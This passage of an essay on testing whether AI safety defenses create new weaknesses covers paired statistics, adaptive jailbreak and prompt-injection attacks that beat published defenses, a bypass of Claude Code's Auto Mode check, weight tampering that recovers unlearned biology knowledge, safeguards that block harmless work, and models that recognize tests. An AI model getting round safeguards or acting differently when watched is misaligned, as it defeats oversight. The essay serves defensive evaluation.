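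Suppose the attack's success rate again rises from 10% to 15%, with 8% of prompts working on both versions, 7% only on the defended model and 2% only on the undefended one. The test then needs about 275 prompts instead of 680, or about 520 with the correction for 20 classes. If the results on the two versions were independent, *b* would be 13.5% and *c* would be 8.5%, and pairing would not reduce the number of prompts needed. A defense that changes the model a lot will probably fall between these two cases, so a small pilot test is a sensible way to estimate *b* and *c*.

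### Setting the largest acceptable increase

A defense may make an attack more successful even if a test finds no significant increase. Suppose an attack works on 20 of 200 prompts without the defense and 26 of 200 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 9. The increase isn't statistically significant, but the attack's success rate might have nearly doubled.

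The developer can avoid this by setting a limit on the increase in advance and approving the defense only if the whole confidence interval lies below it. Medical researchers do the same when they test whether a cheaper drug is acceptably close to an existing one. If the rate is 10% without the defense and the defense has no effect on it, the developer needs about 570 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of showing that any increase is below 5 percentage points. A limit of 2 points requires about 3,500.

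This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a small test produces a wide interval, which makes the defense fail. The rule can also reject good defenses. If a harmless defense has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has about a 1% chance of passing all 20. Raising its chance of passing all 20 to 80% takes about 1,300 prompts per version for each class, even with the 5-point limit.

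The limit should depend on the harm. A five-point rise in the attack success rate may be tolerable for rude answers but not for help with weapons. For rare and serious attacks, a limit on the ratio makes more sense, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point but means ten times as many successful attacks.

Attacks that almost always work on the undefended model need a different test because their success rate has little room to rise. The tester can reduce the number of tries or the time allowed until the undefended model resists some of the attacks, then test the defended and undefended models under the same limits.

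### Why fixed attack sets mislead

Many researchers test defenses on a published list of attacks. Most of these attacks were listed because they worked on an earlier model, and the defense's designers may have trained the model on them or on similar ones. A low success rate can therefore mean only that the model has learned to resist attacks like those on the list.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to each defense. Some attacks were automated and improved over many rounds using feedback from the system. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

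| Defense | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two defenses that change the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, trained against prompt injection | 2% | 96% |

Adaptive attacks also succeeded every time against circuit breakers and more than 90% of the time against Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google. PIGuard did best of the four filters tested, but attacks still got past it 71% of the time. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human attacker succeeded in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand because attacks can also fool automated judges.

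These failures are against target attacks, so they don't show that the defenses made anything worse. The closest the paper comes to a before-and-after comparison is the researchers' remark that they noticed no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without defenses that change the prompt.

Adaptive attacks make a fair comparison harder, because an attack tuned to one version may not suit the other. Suppose an attack tuned to the defended model succeeds 90% of the time on that model and 40% of the time on the undefended one, while an attack tuned to the undefended model succeeds 95% of the time on that model. The defense has made little difference, but testing both models with only the first attack would suggest a large regression. Testing both with only attacks tuned to the undefended model can hide a real regression. Attackers should therefore get the same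 time and resources to adapt to each version.

A recent case shows how much the results of fixed and targeted tests can differ. Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test in which an outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this system that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

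Even if attackers use no new kind of attack, zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Neither test shows whether Auto Mode made users less safe than before. That would require a comparison with the safeguard it replaced, in which real users approved or rejected each action.

### What Amulet can reveal

Testers can use *AMULET*, a software library that Waheed and colleagues released for studying side effects. It covers eight risks, including membership inference, poisoning, model theft and discrimination. Its attacks and defenses share a format, so a tester can apply a defense and then run attacks from other categories on the defended model. Adding support for language models required three new modules and no changes to the existing ones.

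Waheed and colleagues studied whether adversarial training makes a classifier easier to steal. The attacker trains a copy on the classifier's answers. They measured the attack's success by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy matches the original's answer. Fidelity often rose as the adversarial training got stronger, and they suggest that this training may make theft easier.

Their table for this experiment has no theft result for the undefended model, though. Another experiment in the same paper does, on slightly different models, and it makes the conclusion less convincing:

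| Dataset | Undefended | Mildest adversarial training | Strongest adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 99.1% | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.9% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| LFW faces | 94.6% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 86.8% |

The strongest training clearly raised fidelity on only two of the four datasets. On LFW, the defense lowered the model's accuracy from 83% to 66%, so the attacker was copying a much worse model almost perfectly. Every table should include the undefended model so that readers can see such drops.

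The library covers many risks but offers only one or two attacks for each, and a weak attack can miss a regression that a stronger one would find. For example, the membership inference attack barely worked on a well-trained face classifier, so Waheed and colleagues used a deliberately overfitted model to check it. They also treat changes of less than 5 percentage points as insignificant unless otherwise stated. That is reasonable for small experiments, but it could hide an increase that matters in a product with millions of users.

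*AMULET* can't yet combine two defenses that act during training, such as adversarial training and differential privacy. Its published list of attacks also doesn't include jailbreaks, so a chatbot developer would have to add those.

### What tampering with the weights can reveal

Attackers who have a model's weights can change them, and testers can do the same to look for weaknesses that no known prompt exploits. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of testing to designing a building for several times its expected load.

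Researchers made 64 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using eight unlearning methods meant to remove dangerous biology knowledge, and added one publicly released version. They ran 11 attacks to recover the knowledge. Five attacks changed only the input, and six changed the model's weights or internal states. The table shows accuracy for some of the methods on a multiple-choice test of the unlearned subject. Guessing would score about 25%.

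| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting, the method behind circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting resisted input attacks almost perfectly, but tampering recovered most of the knowledge, so the method had mainly hidden it. An evaluation that used only input attacks would have missed this. TAR resisted tampering best but left the model barely fluent. On six of the eight methods, a single step of further training raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

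The top row matters for finding regressions. Under tampering, none of the best versions of the unlearned models scored higher than the original did under the same kind of attack. The defenses often failed, but they didn't make this knowledge easier to obtain.

Tampering also gave a cautious estimate of how well other attacks would work. The better of two further-training attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then checked this with an attack that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, had kept secret from the rest of the team. The further-training attacks matched or beat the secret attack on 60 of the 65 models. This illustrates the procedure's third step, because the people building the defenses couldn't prepare for an attack they hadn't seen.

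The 65 models provide narrower evidence than 65 unrelated models would, because they all come from one base model and most are snapshots from the same eight training runs. In a smaller test of jailbreaks on nine models, tampering again tended to be more successful than input attacks, but the researchers found no clear correlation between the success of the two.

A tampering test also overstates the danger from someone who can only chat with a hosted model, since that person can't change its weights. All 11 attacks were designed to recover knowledge or get harmful answers, so they can't show whether a defense made the model leak its training data or made its refusals easier to exploit.

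### What AI companies publish

Anthropic has published some results with and without safeguards. According to VentureBeat, when Claude Opus 4.8 was tested as a browser agent and could reason before acting, prompt injection succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In the Opus 4.6 test, safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Both comparisons measure how well safeguards work against an attack they target. To find a side effect, a company would have to make the same comparison for attacks the safeguards don't target.

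*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic's general-access Fable models and restricted Mythos models are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Comparing the two could show, for example, whether the stricter safeguards let an attacker block more legitimate work. It couldn't show the effects of refusal training, because both versions have had it.

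Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, which Anthropic used to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. This version would be a useful baseline for privacy attacks, but it differs from the released model in many ways, so comparing the two can't show which defense caused a change. Like any model without refusal training, it's also a poor baseline for jailbreaks.

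The same system card covers adaptive attackers in coding, computer use and web browsing, as well as tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios succeeded. That's a strong result, but the true success rate on similar scenarios could still be about 2%, and a new kind of attack could do better.

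OpenAI has also moved toward stronger attacks. According to VentureBeat, the prompt injection section of the April 2026 GPT-5.5 system card reported tests of only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explained that the company's newest models had already reached the top of the scale on common robustness tests, so those tests could no longer show improvement. OpenAI had therefore trained an automated attacker against a range of defending models.

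The Hacker News (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with this attacker, failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct prompt injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the later GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, which arrive through outside content. If these scores are the percentages of attacks blocked, indirect attacks succeeded almost 300 times as often as direct ones. A single average would have hidden that difference. But neither source's figures compare the same model with and without a defense.

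Companies do disclose results that got worse. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 got worse in some ways at responding to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more harmless ones too. These disclosures are valuable, but they again compare one model with its predecessor.

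The response to the self-harm problem shows why the complete product needs its own test. Anthropic largely fixed the problem by changing claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Customers who build their own products on the model write their own system prompts, so they may not get the fix. The Opus 5 system card reports results with the claude.ai safety instructions and without a system prompt, and the model handled harmful requests better with the instructions.

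Models that recognize tests are a problem for every method here. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a measurement of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states. Awareness of being tested appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated behavior test, compared with 32% for Opus 5. Test awareness could distort a before-and-after comparison if a defense changes how often the model notices the test. The defended model might then look safer in testing without being safer in use. Testers could measure this awareness in both versions and check whether the results change when the prompts look more like ordinary use.

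### Cost and unknown attacks

A large company can afford to send 52,000 prompts to a model, but preparing strong attacks often costs much more. Based on figures from Nasr and colleagues, one well-known automated attack needs about 256,000 queries to build a single attack string. Doing this separately for 680 prompts would take about 174 million queries per version. Human testers spending half an hour on each prompt would need 340 hours per version.

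A developer can use fewer attempts by screening first. With 250 prompts per version and a lenient test with a 20% false-alarm rate, the screen would catch about 80% of rises from 10% to 15%. For 20 classes, that takes 10,000 attempts on the two versions. If the screen flags five classes, testing those properly on new prompts takes about 10,000 more, for a total of about 20,000 instead of 52,000. But a real increase has to be detected twice, which reduces the chance of finding it to about 64%.

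An evaluation can't test attacks that nobody has thought of. But Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in how well their 11 attacks worked across the unlearned models. Evaluators who test a modest selection of attacks may therefore learn a lot about others with the same aim. They're much less likely to learn anything about attacks with a different aim, such as membership inference.

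Hidden attack classes give a rough idea of what the designers missed. If a developer tests five hidden classes and finds no regression, up to 45% of all attack classes could still have one, at the 95% confidence level, even if the five were a random sample. With 20 hidden classes, the limit would be about 14%. In practice the sample isn't random, because testers choose from attacks they know, so the true uncertainty is larger.

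After release, the developer can run a newly discovered attack on both the defended model and the saved undefended copy to find out whether the defense made the attack possible, made it worse or had no effect on it.

### Who should decide?

An evaluation can measure two risks, but it can't decide how much each one matters. Suppose a defense lowers the success of attack A by 35 percentage points and raises that of attack B by 5. If the number of attempts stays the same, the total expected harm falls when

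35 × (attempts at A × harm per success) > 5 × (attempts at B × harm per success).

B would have to matter seven times as much as A to cancel the benefit. This comparison helps organize the argument, but nobody knows these numbers well, and attackers will probably switch to whichever attack works better.

When both attacks lead to the same harm, the developer is usually in the best position to choose, because it knows the system and the same people gain and lose from the defense. When the risk moves to other people, such as those in the training data, the developer has a conflict of interest. Someone who represents those people, such as a privacy regulator or an independent reviewer, should at least help set the acceptable limit before the results are known.

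Companies currently make many of these choices themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin for its cyber safeguards because the model had become more capable, accepting that the safeguards would block some harmless work. Vetted organizations can apply for Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity. Offering two levels avoids forcing the same compromise on everyone, but it also lets the company decide who counts as a legitimate defender.

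The limits should be strictest for models whose weights a developer plans to publish. A developer can withdraw a faulty safeguard from a hosted model within hours, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.
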